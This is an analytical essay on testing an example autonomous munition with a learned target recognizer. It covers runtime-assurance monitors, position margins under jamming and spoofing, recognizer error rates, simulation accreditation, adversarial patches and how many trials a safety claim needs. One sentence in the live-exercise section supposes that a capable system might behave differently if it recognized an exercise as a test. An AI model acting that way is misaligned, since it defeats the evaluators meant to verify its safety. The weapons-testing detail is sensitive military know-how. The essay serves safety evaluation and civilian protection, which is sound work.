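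The reply is weaker for commanders than for operators. R3 and R4 deal directly with the operator's last few seconds, but none of the four requirements directly tests the commander's most important decision, whether to send the munition into a particular box. R1 and R2 make the munition more predictable, but they do not show that a commander understands what a rate of 1 in 1,000 means on a road with 200 trucks. The directive requires senior officials to verify before fielding that training and doctrine allow commanders as well as operators to exercise judgment, so they need evidence about commanders too. Testers could collect some by asking commanders to predict, before each trial, what the munition will encounter and what it will do, and then comparing the predictions with the results.

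## Limits on place, time and target enforced around a learned component

Test flights alone can't prove that the example munition meets R1, which requires it to keep its attacks within the box and the 20 minutes. Proving it from the software is also difficult if the learned component influences where the munition goes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial, says that learned controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

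Designers therefore often leave the learned component unproved and put a boundary around it that they can prove. Runtime assurance does this with a simple, separately verified monitor that overrides the complex component near a set limit. The monitor gets no harder to verify as the component becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the component. That helps with a target recognizer, which they may retrain often. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the component itself.

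### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a well-known runtime assurance system that protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

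Auto GCAS has a monitor, a switching rule and a fallback action. The monitor receives measurements such as position and speed and, in many designs, the next command from the pilot or autopilot. The switching rule determines when to override that command. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and takes over when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. The fallback is a fixed maneuver that engineers verified in advance.

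The example munition's monitor could read the munition's position, speed and clock. The fallback could be to break off any attack, turn toward the middle of the box and circle there. The learned component could request a dive, but the munition would dive only if the monitor allowed it.

The switching rule must check whether the fallback can still keep the system within its limits from its current state, not just whether the munition is inside the box now. Only then is the state safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so at that speed a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs at least about 125 meters of room to be safe.

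The proof that a monitor works rests on two facts:

- From any safe state, the fallback leads only to other safe states.
- The monitor calculates where each command would take the munition and passes the command on only if the result is a safe state. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

If the munition starts in a safe state, it will still be in one after the first command, and by the same reasoning after every later one. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned component works, so it holds even if the component's commands are random or deliberately wrong.

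### What formal verification can prove

The monitor could itself contain a mistake, and a second monitor added to check it would need checking too. Engineers therefore make the monitor simple enough for formal verification, which uses mathematics instead of trials to prove that a design has a stated property. In model checking, software searches a finite model of the system for any state that breaks a rule. In theorem proving, engineers use software to build a proof step by step. Static analysis finds certain faults in code without running it.

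These methods suit a monitor that compares a position with four lines on a map and a time with a deadline much better than they suit a large learned recognizer. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that formal verification can require a lot of computation for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. A more basic problem is that nobody can define "armored vehicle" exactly in terms of pixels, so engineers have no precise property to prove about the recognizer.

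The monitor also has to be separate from the component it watches. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a monitor that is completely independent of the main controller, so the controller can carry out the mission while the monitor enforces safety. The Department recommends isolating safety-critical code from other code so that faults are less likely to spread between them. If the munition's recognizer and monitor shared memory, a bug in the recognizer could overwrite the box's coordinates, and the proof would no longer apply.

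Even a correct proof covers only a mathematical model of the munition. If the real munition turns more slowly than the model, some states that the proof treats as safe are unsafe. Engineers can allow for such differences by adding disturbances to the model, such as wind up to a chosen maximum, and proving that the munition stays safe under all of them. This shrinks the set of safe states, and wind above the maximum still invalidates the guarantee. The proof also cannot show that the limits themselves are right, so if someone enters the wrong coordinates, a monitor that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong boundary.

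### The X-62A test flights

The Air Force has tested learned components in flight on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Under the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developers first loaded learned agents onto the jet in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023. The agents flew under safety monitors, with pilots aboard who could take over. They flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, starting with defensive maneuvers and then making nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

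The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Verifying a learned pilot again after each round of changes would be very slow, so a fixed monitor is attractive. But the monitor's proof remains valid only if the changes don't alter the monitor, and the "flight-critical" software may have included the monitor's own code.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested a monitor directly. In five X-62A flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The monitor blends the pilot's command with a fallback, a level 180-degree turn, instead of switching abruptly between them. It gives the fallback more weight as the jet nears a limit. The fallback's share of control is *e*^(−*βh*), where *h* measures how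 close the predicted recovery path comes to a limit and *β* sets how sharply the monitor reacts. When *h* is zero, the fallback has full control.

The monitor kept the jet behind its geofence, a virtual boundary in the air, and between altitudes of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but in some tests the g-force exceeded its limit of 4 by a fraction of a g. The monitor's commands had stayed within the limit, but the jet's real controls behaved in more complicated ways than the simple model of them. Under a requirement that allows no violations, such as R1, those tests would fail.

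The monitor was also cautious, stepping in relatively far above the altitude floor. Such caution is a common weakness. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) describe existing designs as overly conservative and say they can still, in principle, allow violations.

The 2024 flights tested the monitor with a pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits, not with a learned agent in control. That is a demanding test, but a learned agent might send combinations of commands that no pilot would try. Lockheed Martin's AI has since flown missile-evasion tests on the X-62A, according to BoltFlight's undated article *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests Aboard U.S. Air Force*.

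The X-62A's tests also left out some of the hardest problems of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the omissions. The flights are therefore good evidence that a monitor can enforce a boundary when the aircraft's position is known, but much weaker evidence that it could do so for a munition that has to find its own targets while an enemy jams it.

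### A safety margin for R1

A monitor for R1 relies on a measured position, which is never exact, so it enforces a line some distance inside the one the commander drew. Suppose the munition's position error across the boundary follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50 meters. Such an error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations in a given direction about 1 time in 1,000. To keep the chance of crossing the commander's line below 1 in 1,000, the monitor needs a margin of 3.09 × 50, or about 155 meters.

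The monitor also needs time to react. If 1 second passes between the measurement and the fallback, a munition flying at 40 meters per second travels another 40 meters. The enforced line then has to be about 195 meters inside the permitted one. That leaves the munition a box of 4.61 by 4.61 kilometers, 85 percent of the area the commander assigned.

That margin is enough only if the fallback works instantly, for example by making the warhead safe. If the munition has to turn around, it also needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is the square of the speed divided by *g* tan *φ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 40 meters per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 163 meters. Adding it brings the total margin to 358 meters, which leaves 73 percent of the box.

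A bell curve never reaches zero, so no margin can meet R1 literally, and the program office has to choose a small probability of crossing that it will accept. On paper, only about 83 more meters of margin would reduce the chance of crossing from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, but this assumes the bell curve is accurate for extremely rare errors, which testers almost never observe. The 1 in 1,000 figure also applies to a single approach to the line. Over ten approaches with unrelated errors, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 1 percent.

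Commanders could also unintentionally defeat the margin. If they know the munition avoids the edge of its box, they may draw a larger box to recover the lost strip, which would put the permitted boundary beyond the area they wanted to attack.

The time limit is easier to enforce because the munition's clock is very accurate over 20 minutes. A dive takes 10 seconds and the monitor's delay is 1 second, so the monitor should refuse any dive that the munition requests after 19 minutes and 49 seconds.

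### Jammed and false positions

If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition has to estimate its position from its own measured motion, and the error grows over time. The monitor can widen the margin in response. The table uses the same 1 in 1,000 chance and 1-second delay, and leaves out room for turning.

| Standard deviation of position error | Margin | Share of the box still usable |
|---|---|---|
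| 10 m | 71 m | 94% |
| 50 m | 195 m | 85% |
| 150 m | 504 m | 64% |
| 400 m | 1,276 m | 24% |
| 800 m | 2,512 m | None |

At 800 meters, the margin reaches past the middle of the box, so the monitor could not allow an attack anywhere. A munition built this way would become useless under prolonged jamming, and its designers would face pressure to reduce the margin.

Spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false navigation signals, is harder to handle. A spoofed receiver may report a position that is 500 meters wrong while estimating that its error is small. The monitor would then allow an attack outside the box, even though its software was working as the engineers had proved it would. The Department of Defense lists both jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that designers must account for.

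Designers can add a check for bad data. Auto GCAS, for example, does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a jet with faulty navigation data might roll upside down and pull toward the ground. The munition could similarly compare its satellite position with the position it estimates from its own motion, and treat a large disagreement as a failure. But an enemy could shift the false satellite position slowly enough for the difference to look like ordinary drift.

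### Why a monitor cannot enforce "only armored vehicles"

A monitor can enforce geographic and time limits because the munition can measure its position and the time without recognizing anything. But a rule such as "attack only armored vehicles" depends on the learned component's perception, which may be wrong. If the component mistakes a bus for a tank, a monitor that relies on that classification will allow the attack. Checking the component's confidence score won't prevent this if the wrong classification scores high.

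A separate sensor could catch some mistakes. If the munition measured each vehicle's length with a laser, the monitor could block attacks on anything shorter than 5 meters. That would protect most cars but not buses or trucks. The monitor could also enforce a no-attack zone around a hospital at known coordinates, with a margin for position error, but the zone wouldn't protect an ambulance that had left it.

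Another option is to check whether the component's input is unfamiliar. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes monitors that measure how far the data in use differ from the training data and raise an alert above a threshold. This could reveal some cases of distribution shift, but the recognizer may still read an unfamiliar image correctly or misclassify a familiar-looking bus. Because the threshold is statistical, engineers can prove that the monitor applies it correctly, but not that it will catch the recognizer's mistakes.

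Limits on place and time reduce the danger to civilians, because a smaller box or a shorter search usually means the munition encounters fewer civilian vehicles. But it could hit a school bus in the middle of the box after 10 minutes and still satisfy R1.

### When no fallback is safe

The proof behind runtime assurance requires a fallback that keeps the system safe. A ground vehicle can often stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but some systems have no safe fallback. The example munition can circle only until its battery runs out, and then it has to come down with its warhead.

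Each way of ending the flight has a drawback. The munition could make its warhead safe and crash, but the wreck might injure someone or leave explosives for a civilian to find. It could explode in the air, which would scatter fragments. It could fly to a disposal area that the commander chose before launch, but it might not get there if jamming had disrupted its navigation. The directive also allows the munition to request operator input, but that won't work if the enemy is jamming the radio too. The program office therefore has to decide in advance how the munition should end its flight when it can't contact the operator.

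Safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If its monitors respond to the most urgent danger first, it may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. The same conflict could arise if the example munition had to climb over a hill at the edge of its box.

The munition can no longer break off in the last 3 seconds of a dive, so the monitor has to establish before then that the impact will be inside the box. If the target is driving toward the edge at 60 kilometers per hour, the monitor has to add another 50 meters to the margin or block the attack.

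## Testing a learned component, from data set to live exercise

A monitor can keep the example munition inside its box, but it can't establish that the vehicle below is armored. Evidence for that has to come from testing the learned component, and the component must meet R2's limit of 1 attack in 1,000 encounters with non-targets.

No single kind of test provides enough evidence. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Testers can examine a very large number of situations only by simplifying them, and the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. Programs should therefore begin with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then run fewer, more realistic tests on larger assemblies. The early results help testers choose conditions for the later trials. Most live flights should test conditions in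 which the recognizer might either succeed or fail, because testers learn little from a flight when the outcome is already clear.

### Held-out data

The cheapest test uses labeled images that engineers kept out of training, typically 10 to 30 percent of the collection. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes how developers can test on one part of these images while outside testers keep another part to themselves. The separation matters because developers who check every new version against the same images will gradually favor versions that happen to suit those images.

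Testers run the recognizer on the images and count its answers. They can then calculate four measures:

- **Recall** is the share of armored vehicles that the recognizer finds.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of other objects that it mistakes for armored vehicles.
- **Precision** is the share of its detections that really are armored vehicles.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all its answers that are correct.

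Accuracy can be nearly meaningless when targets are rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts terrorists are not about to attack. It would be right 99.99999 percent of the time and never give a warning.

Testing a component on images kept out of its training set can reveal that it has memorized its training images or was trained on too few examples of some vehicle. The test can also reveal "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many pictures of giraffes. Similarly, a recognizer trained mostly on pictures of tanks might report tanks that aren't there.

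Held-out images can't expose a weakness they share with the training images. A camera that films a bus at 25 frames per second soon produces hundreds of nearly identical pictures. If engineers split these at random between the training and test sets, the recognizer can score well by memorizing that bus. Holding out all images of certain vehicles, places and days makes the test harder and more informative.

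### From a laboratory score to a battlefield rate

Suppose the recognizer has a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the munitions search an area with 20 armored vehicles and 980 other objects. The recognizer will find about 19 of the armored vehicles and mistake about 10 of the other objects for armored vehicles. If the munitions attacked everything the recognizer identified as an armored vehicle, about a third of the attacks would be wrong.

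At R2's limit of 0.1 percent, the recognizer would make about 1 false detection for every 19 true ones, so about one attack in 20 would still be wrong. Reducing that to one in 100 in this area would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 percent.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are armored vehicles, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then the share of attacks that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. The table holds recall at 95 percent and varies the number of armored vehicles.

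| Armored vehicles per 1,000 objects | Wrong attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate | Wrong attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 34% | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 17% |
| 1 | 91% | 51% |

The same recognizer could be acceptable against an armored column and indefensible on a road where one tank might be hiding.

R2 applies to whole encounters, but a laboratory score usually applies to single images. If the munition dives as soon as one image looks like a tank, and each image has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance that it attacks a bus within one second, or 25 images, is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent. Consecutive images of a bus look alike, so their errors are related and the true chance is between 1 and 22 percent. Making the munition wait for several detections in a row would do little to protect a bus that resembles a tank throughout the encounter.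 Testers therefore have to run the component on whole video sequences and count the attacks.

### When the scene or the camouflage changes

The calculation holds only if the laboratory rates hold in the field, and recent experiments found very large drops. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a neural network on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. The network named the type correctly 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle and most of its surroundings, and trained and tested the network on only a thin frame of ground at the edge of each image. It still scored 73.3 percent, against 10 percent for guessing, because the training and test images share the same ground clutter.

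A newer set of radar images shows 40 models of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained the network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and it scored 96.8 percent on unused images from the same terrain. In factory, urban and woodland scenes it scored 22.8 percent. Showing it only the vehicle raised that to 30.8 percent, so misleading backgrounds explain part of the drop but not most of it. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 percent.

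Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. Shaya measured an average accuracy of 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The example munition's view of a vehicle steepens as it dives, so a recognizer trained on images from level flight could become less accurate just as the attack begins.

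Adding training data for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the others. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on the missing types at a 45-degree gap was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had such images. The network mostly mistook the missing types for ones it had seen at that angle. If engineers gave the munition winter images of tanks but none of buses, it might start to mistake buses in snow for tanks. Testers should therefore measure false alarms again even after an update meant only to improve recall.

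In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects the detection of military vehicles. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The detector's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on a 100-point scale that combines naming the vehicle correctly with locating it accurately.

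The researchers then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing plain black bars over the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so nearly half the benefit may have come from training on partly hidden vehicles. But the editing model was bad at imitating multispectral camouflage, and the score on that type fell from 75.4 to 70.9. After tuning the editing model on 14 examples and using more artificial images, Stein and colleagues got 79.8 on multispectral camouflage, but only 64.9 on camouflage overall. Engineers can prepare a recognizer for camouflage they have seen, though this can make it worse at recognizing other kinds. It is much harder to prepare one for camouflage that the enemy has not yet used.

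Detectors that use heat-sensing cameras can have similar trouble. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector found 70 to 93 percent of the targets in three common test sets but only 30 percent in satellite images of tiny ships, where its false-alarm rate was at least about 300 times higher.

None of these scores can be used directly as a value for R2. Shaya and Stein's team tested their systems on telling similar vehicles apart, which is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and Stein's photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground. But the results are strong evidence that a score from one collection of images may not hold in another place.

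Camouflage can also endanger civilians without causing extra false alarms. If it cut recall from 95 to 60 percent in the area with 20 armored vehicles, the recognizer would find 12 of them instead of 19 and still make about 10 false detections at the 1 percent rate. The share of wrong attacks would rise from 34 to 45 percent because there would be fewer correct ones.

### Simulation and the search for failures

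A simulation lets testers study whole flights. Engineers build digital models of the terrain, vehicles, weather, camera and munition, connect them to the recognizer's actual software, and count what the munition attacks. This can reveal faults that tests on still images can't, such as the munition losing sight of a tank behind a barn and then tracking a tractor on the other side.

The Department of Defense writes that simulations running faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, but warns that some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed. At that speed, 100,000 simulated searches of 20 minutes each would take one computer almost four years, or 1,000 computers about 33 hours.

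Testers can choose these scenarios in several ways. In automatic domain randomization, a program varies the light, weather, terrain, sensor noise and position of objects, producing combinations a person might not think of. In failure path testing, testers supply bad inputs, such as a frozen video feed, and check that the system fails safely.

Boundary testing looks for conditions in which a small change produces a very different result. For example, the recognizer might give a fuel truck a low score when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, but a score high enough for an attack at 10 degrees. If the score crosses the attack threshold only once between those angles, a program can repeatedly halve the interval and locate the crossing to within a degree in five more runs. When many conditions vary at once, the program fits a simple statistical model to the results so far and runs new simulations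 where the predicted score changes fastest. A related method, automated outlier search, flags results that lie far from the normal pattern.

These searches are good at finding failures but can't show how common they are. If a program searches for conditions that cause failures and finds 50 wrongful attacks in 1,000 runs, the munition does not necessarily have a 5 percent error rate. To estimate the rate for R2, testers need a separate set of simulated encounters in which each kind occurs about as often as it would in use.

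The hardest faults to find are those caused by something missing from the simulation. The Department of Defense considers missing features particularly dangerous for machine learning because a learned component may react to details that people ignore. For example, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how radar simulators simplify the physics, so recognizers trained on their images do poorly on real measurements. It proposes combining two simulators built on different principles, in the hope that together they resemble reality more closely.

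### Accrediting a simulation for a stated use

A simulation must be accredited before simulated flights can replace live data in an operational evaluation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines accreditation as official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulation could be good enough to compare two search patterns but not to estimate how often the munition attacks buses.

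The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the procedure for operational tests, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The program describes the intended use and the conditions that the simulation has to cover.
2. An operational test agency sets the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate.
3. Testers collect live data under matching conditions and compare them with the simulated results. They may not validate the simulation with data that engineers used to build it.
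4. The simulation's managers report its errors, limits and uncertainty.
5. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulation, normally before the runs that count as evidence.

Other agencies check parts of the simulated world. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, which would include the enemy's tanks.

Choosing what to compare is difficult for a rare event such as a wrongful attack. If the example munition meets R2 exactly, 200 live encounters with trucks will produce 0.2 wrongful attacks on average. Testers would probably see none on the range and none in 200 matching simulated encounters, but this agreement would be very weak evidence that the simulation was accurate. They could learn more by comparing the recognizer's scores for each truck. If real trucks tended to score higher than simulated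 ones, the simulation would be making trucks too easy to tell from tanks. The highest scores matter most because they lead to attacks. Two sets of scores could have the same average even if only the real trucks came close to the threshold.

More simulated runs would not correct such an error. The Department of Defense distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which does not. If the simulated trucks are unrealistically easy to recognize, even a million flights past them would produce a precise but wrong estimate.

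Accreditation is also weak where live data are missing. Testers can validate parts of a simulation separately, and may sometimes use physical laws to extend results from one set of conditions to another. That may work for the munition's flight in stronger wind, but no comparable law predicts what the recognizer will do in snow, so testers should not use a simulation validated only in summer to estimate the winter error rate. The Department of Defense acknowledges that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation for some conditions.

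The recognizer and its training data are also supposed to be accredited, but in February 2025 the Department of Defense had no published procedures for accrediting machine-learning models and no official guidance for data sets. A program could therefore have clear rules for approving its simulated battlefield but not the recognizer it wanted to test there.

### Testing against deception

Random variation rarely produces the tricks an intelligent enemy would choose. In adversarial testing, testers play the enemy, sometimes using AI, and look for ways to make the system fail. They repeat the tests as they learn more about the system's weaknesses.

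An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to confuse a recognizer. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested such patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats approaching a camera on shore. The patches suppressed detection in up to 29 percent of attempts but never made the system classify a hostile boat as harmless. Physical disguise was more effective and could get a boat past both the camera and a radar check that an object was present.

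Reifschneider then tested a defense based on movement. A boat that heads straight for a protected site at speed is suspicious even if it looks recreational. In tests using recorded tracks of harmless vessels combined with artificial attack runs, a check on how quickly a boat closed on the site flagged 94 to 95 percent of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots, while a simple speed check flagged 12 percent. Attackers could still approach at an angle and stay below both limits, but they would take longer to arrive.

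Flagging a boat on either check also raised false alarms on 12.3 percent of recreational traffic. That rate may be tolerable if an alarm sends a patrol boat to look, but not if it fires a weapon.

For the example munition, testers should try patches, disguises and decoys. An inflatable tank in a village could draw an attack that kills people nearby, so the program office has to decide whether a decoy is a non-target under R2. Passing these tests shows only that the munition resisted the tricks the testers tried. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat.

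### Hardware in the loop and mixed trials

Until this point the recognizer may have run only on laboratory computers. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers run it on the computer that will fly in the munition and feed it simulated images in real time. They check whether its decisions arrive on time and whether it gives the same answers as in earlier tests.

Suppose the recognizer needs 0.05 seconds for an image in the laboratory but 0.5 seconds on the flight computer when the road is crowded. At 40 meters per second, the munition flies 20 meters between results, and a truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour moves about 8 meters. The munition could lose track of which vehicle was the tank. No test on still images would reveal this fault. A test on the flight computer could, but if engineers feed images directly into the computer, they bypass the lens, so the test can't reveal trouble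 with glare, vibration or dirt.

The next step, which the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing, mixes real and simulated elements. Live elements are real people and equipment. In a virtual element, a real person operates a simulated system, and in a constructive one, the people are simulated too. In such a test, a real munition could fly over an empty range while a computer adds buses and tanks to its video and an operator on the ground watches the combined picture.

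Testers can then measure the whole sequence from detection to dive to abort order, with many civilian vehicles in the scene and nobody at risk. They might find that the radio slows down when the munition banks, or that the operator's screen shows the wrong vehicle during a dive. A mixed trial can provide good evidence about timing and communication, as R3 requires, but much less about whether the recognizer would attack a real bus, because the added buses are computer images.

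### The live range

On a live range, the munition flies with an inert warhead over real vehicles that testers have chosen and placed. The testers record what it attacks, how it moves and how its results compare with the simulation's predictions. This is the first test in which real light, dust, engine heat and camera shake all affect the system together.

Testers have to prepare carefully because the equipment can be dangerous. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a neural network, that had already gone through the required safety processes. A team then analyzed the hazards of flying it and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handoffs between the human and the autonomous system. The team made 49 changes to the test procedures.

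Testers can collect many more encounters on the same budget by putting the munition's camera and computer on a small drone that is cheaper to fly than the munition. But the drone may fly more slowly or vibrate differently, so they still need some flights with the real airframe to check that the results carry over.

A range also has a limited number of vehicles and kinds of terrain. If engineers collected the training images there, the recognizer may rely on familiar ground around each vehicle during a live test, which is the problem Shaya found in MSTAR. Moving the vehicles to a place that no training image shows would be a better test, even if it meant fewer flights.

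When the munition does something wrong, testers need to know why. Cognitive instrumentation records what the system sensed, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached a decision. Suppose the munition dives at a truck parked beside a tank. Observers on the ground would see the same failure whether the cause was the training, the software or the camera, so testers check the recording. If the recognizer labeled the truck as a tank, that points to a problem with the training. If it labeled both vehicles correctly but the tracking program swapped the labels, the cause is an ordinary software bug. A blurred image would point to the camera.

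The recordings can also show that the munition attacked the right target for the wrong reason. Testers can take the images that led it to a tank, edit the tank out and run the recognizer again. If the recognizer still reports a tank, it was responding to something else in the scene. The Department of Defense concedes that testers may need other tools to interpret AI components and that the recordings can contain more data than people can easily analyze.

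### Operational test with typical users

In the operational test, soldiers who would normally use the munition employ it in an exercise, following the concept of operations. They plan the search, draw the search box, launch the munition and supervise it, while other units move around them and an opposing force tries to hide from the munition or jam it. Testers measure whether the unit completes its mission and how often the munition attacks something it shouldn't.

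A live exercise can find faults that come from how people use the system and the conditions they use it in. A commander might trust the munition's 95 percent recall and send it into a town, or a tired crew might load yesterday's map. The opposing force might park its vehicles under a bridge, where the engineers collected no images. A recognizer can pass every earlier test and still fail because the army uses it in conditions that the requirements didn't cover.

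Safety rules limit what a live exercise can test, and opposing forces usually imitate an enemy's known methods. There may be few real civilians in the area, and a capable system might behave differently if it could recognize the exercise as a test. An exercise with 50 civilian vehicles is also too small to confirm a limit of 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters, even if the munition attacks none of them.

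Testers can learn more from a small number of flights by first predicting the results in simulation. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense treats a mismatch between realistic trials and earlier large batches of simulated runs as a likely sign of a flaw in the models or assumptions behind those batches. If the munition attacks tanks under a bridge in simulation but hesitates over them in flight, engineers have to correct the simulation and repeat the runs that relied on it. This may change the error rate they had calculated for R2, even though nobody has altered the munition.

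## How many trials a safety claim needs

Testers can calculate how many encounters it takes to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the example munition meets R2's limit of 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 encounters with non-targets.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the munition wrongly attacks a share *p* of the non-targets it meets. It gets through one encounter without a wrongful attack with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* encounters with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a dangerous munition can therefore produce a clean record by luck. For 95 percent confidence, testers need enough encounters that a munition right at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

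(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

They then take logarithms and divide both sides by ln(1 − *p*). That number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Limit on wrongful attacks | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the maximum acceptable error rate gives approximately the number of error-free trials needed to support a safety claim with 95 percent confidence. After 50 encounters without an error, testers can rule out only error rates above about 6 percent.

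R2 therefore requires 2,995 encounters without a wrongful attack. If the munition meets 20 non-targets per search, as in the quiet box, that takes 150 searches, or 50 hours of flying. A single wrongful attack raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters, because the chance of *at most one* failure must now be 5 percent or less.

Testers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan for 2,995 encounters but extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one wrongful attack, a munition right at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

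The shorter test is also hard on good munitions:

| True rate of wrongful attacks | Chance of passing with none in 2,995 | Chance of passing with at most one in 4,740 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

A munition twice as safe as R2 requires would fail the shorter test more than three times in four. A contractor who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a munition about ten times as safe as R2 requires or pay for a longer test. Statisticians call this kind of planning a power analysis. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual that governs accreditation, names it as a way to decide how much data is needed to validate a simulation.

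### What the rule assumes

The calculation is correct only if the encounters are independent of one another, take place under the conditions in which the army will use the munition, and all involve the same system. Each of these assumptions can fail in war.

Testers can easily lose independence between trials by reusing vehicles. Suppose they fly the munition past 20 civilian vehicles 150 times each and record 3,000 clean encounters. Those encounters are closer to 20 independent trials than to 3,000. If the recognizer always mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a tank, there is a two-in-three chance that the 20 include none of the vehicles it mistakes. The munition would then pass with a true error rate of 2 percent, 20 times the limit.

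In combat, similar vehicles often travel together. If the munition mistakes one tractor in a refugee convoy for an armored vehicle, it will probably mistake the others too. Launching more munitions doesn't average out the errors, because all the munitions run the same software. A commander who expects an occasional isolated mistake could see a dozen in one afternoon.

The second assumption, that test conditions match conditions of use, can be false without any sign of it in the test results. Suppose the munition's error rate is 0.05 percent in clear air and 2 percent in smoke. If 1 percent of test encounters are in smoke, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.07 percent. That is within R2's limit of 0.1 percent, and a large enough test would confirm it. In 100,000 simulated encounters, for example, the munition would make about 70 wrongful attacks, few enough to pass with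 95 percent confidence.

On a battlefield where 30 percent of encounters are in smoke, the rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 2, or about 0.64 percent. That is about six times the limit, even though the munition is unchanged. The munition meets R2 only if less than about 2.6 percent of encounters are in smoke.

Testers could catch this in the large simulated test if they sorted the failures by condition, since about 20 of the 70 would come from the 1 percent of encounters in smoke. A live test of 2,995 encounters would include only about 30 in smoke, and the munition would probably make no mistakes in those. Smoke is also common in war because vehicles burn, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can create more smoke.

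R2 is therefore incomplete until the program office adds the mix of conditions. The office could instead require the munition to meet the limit in each condition separately, but then testers would need 2,995 clean encounters in smoke, another 2,995 at night, and so on.

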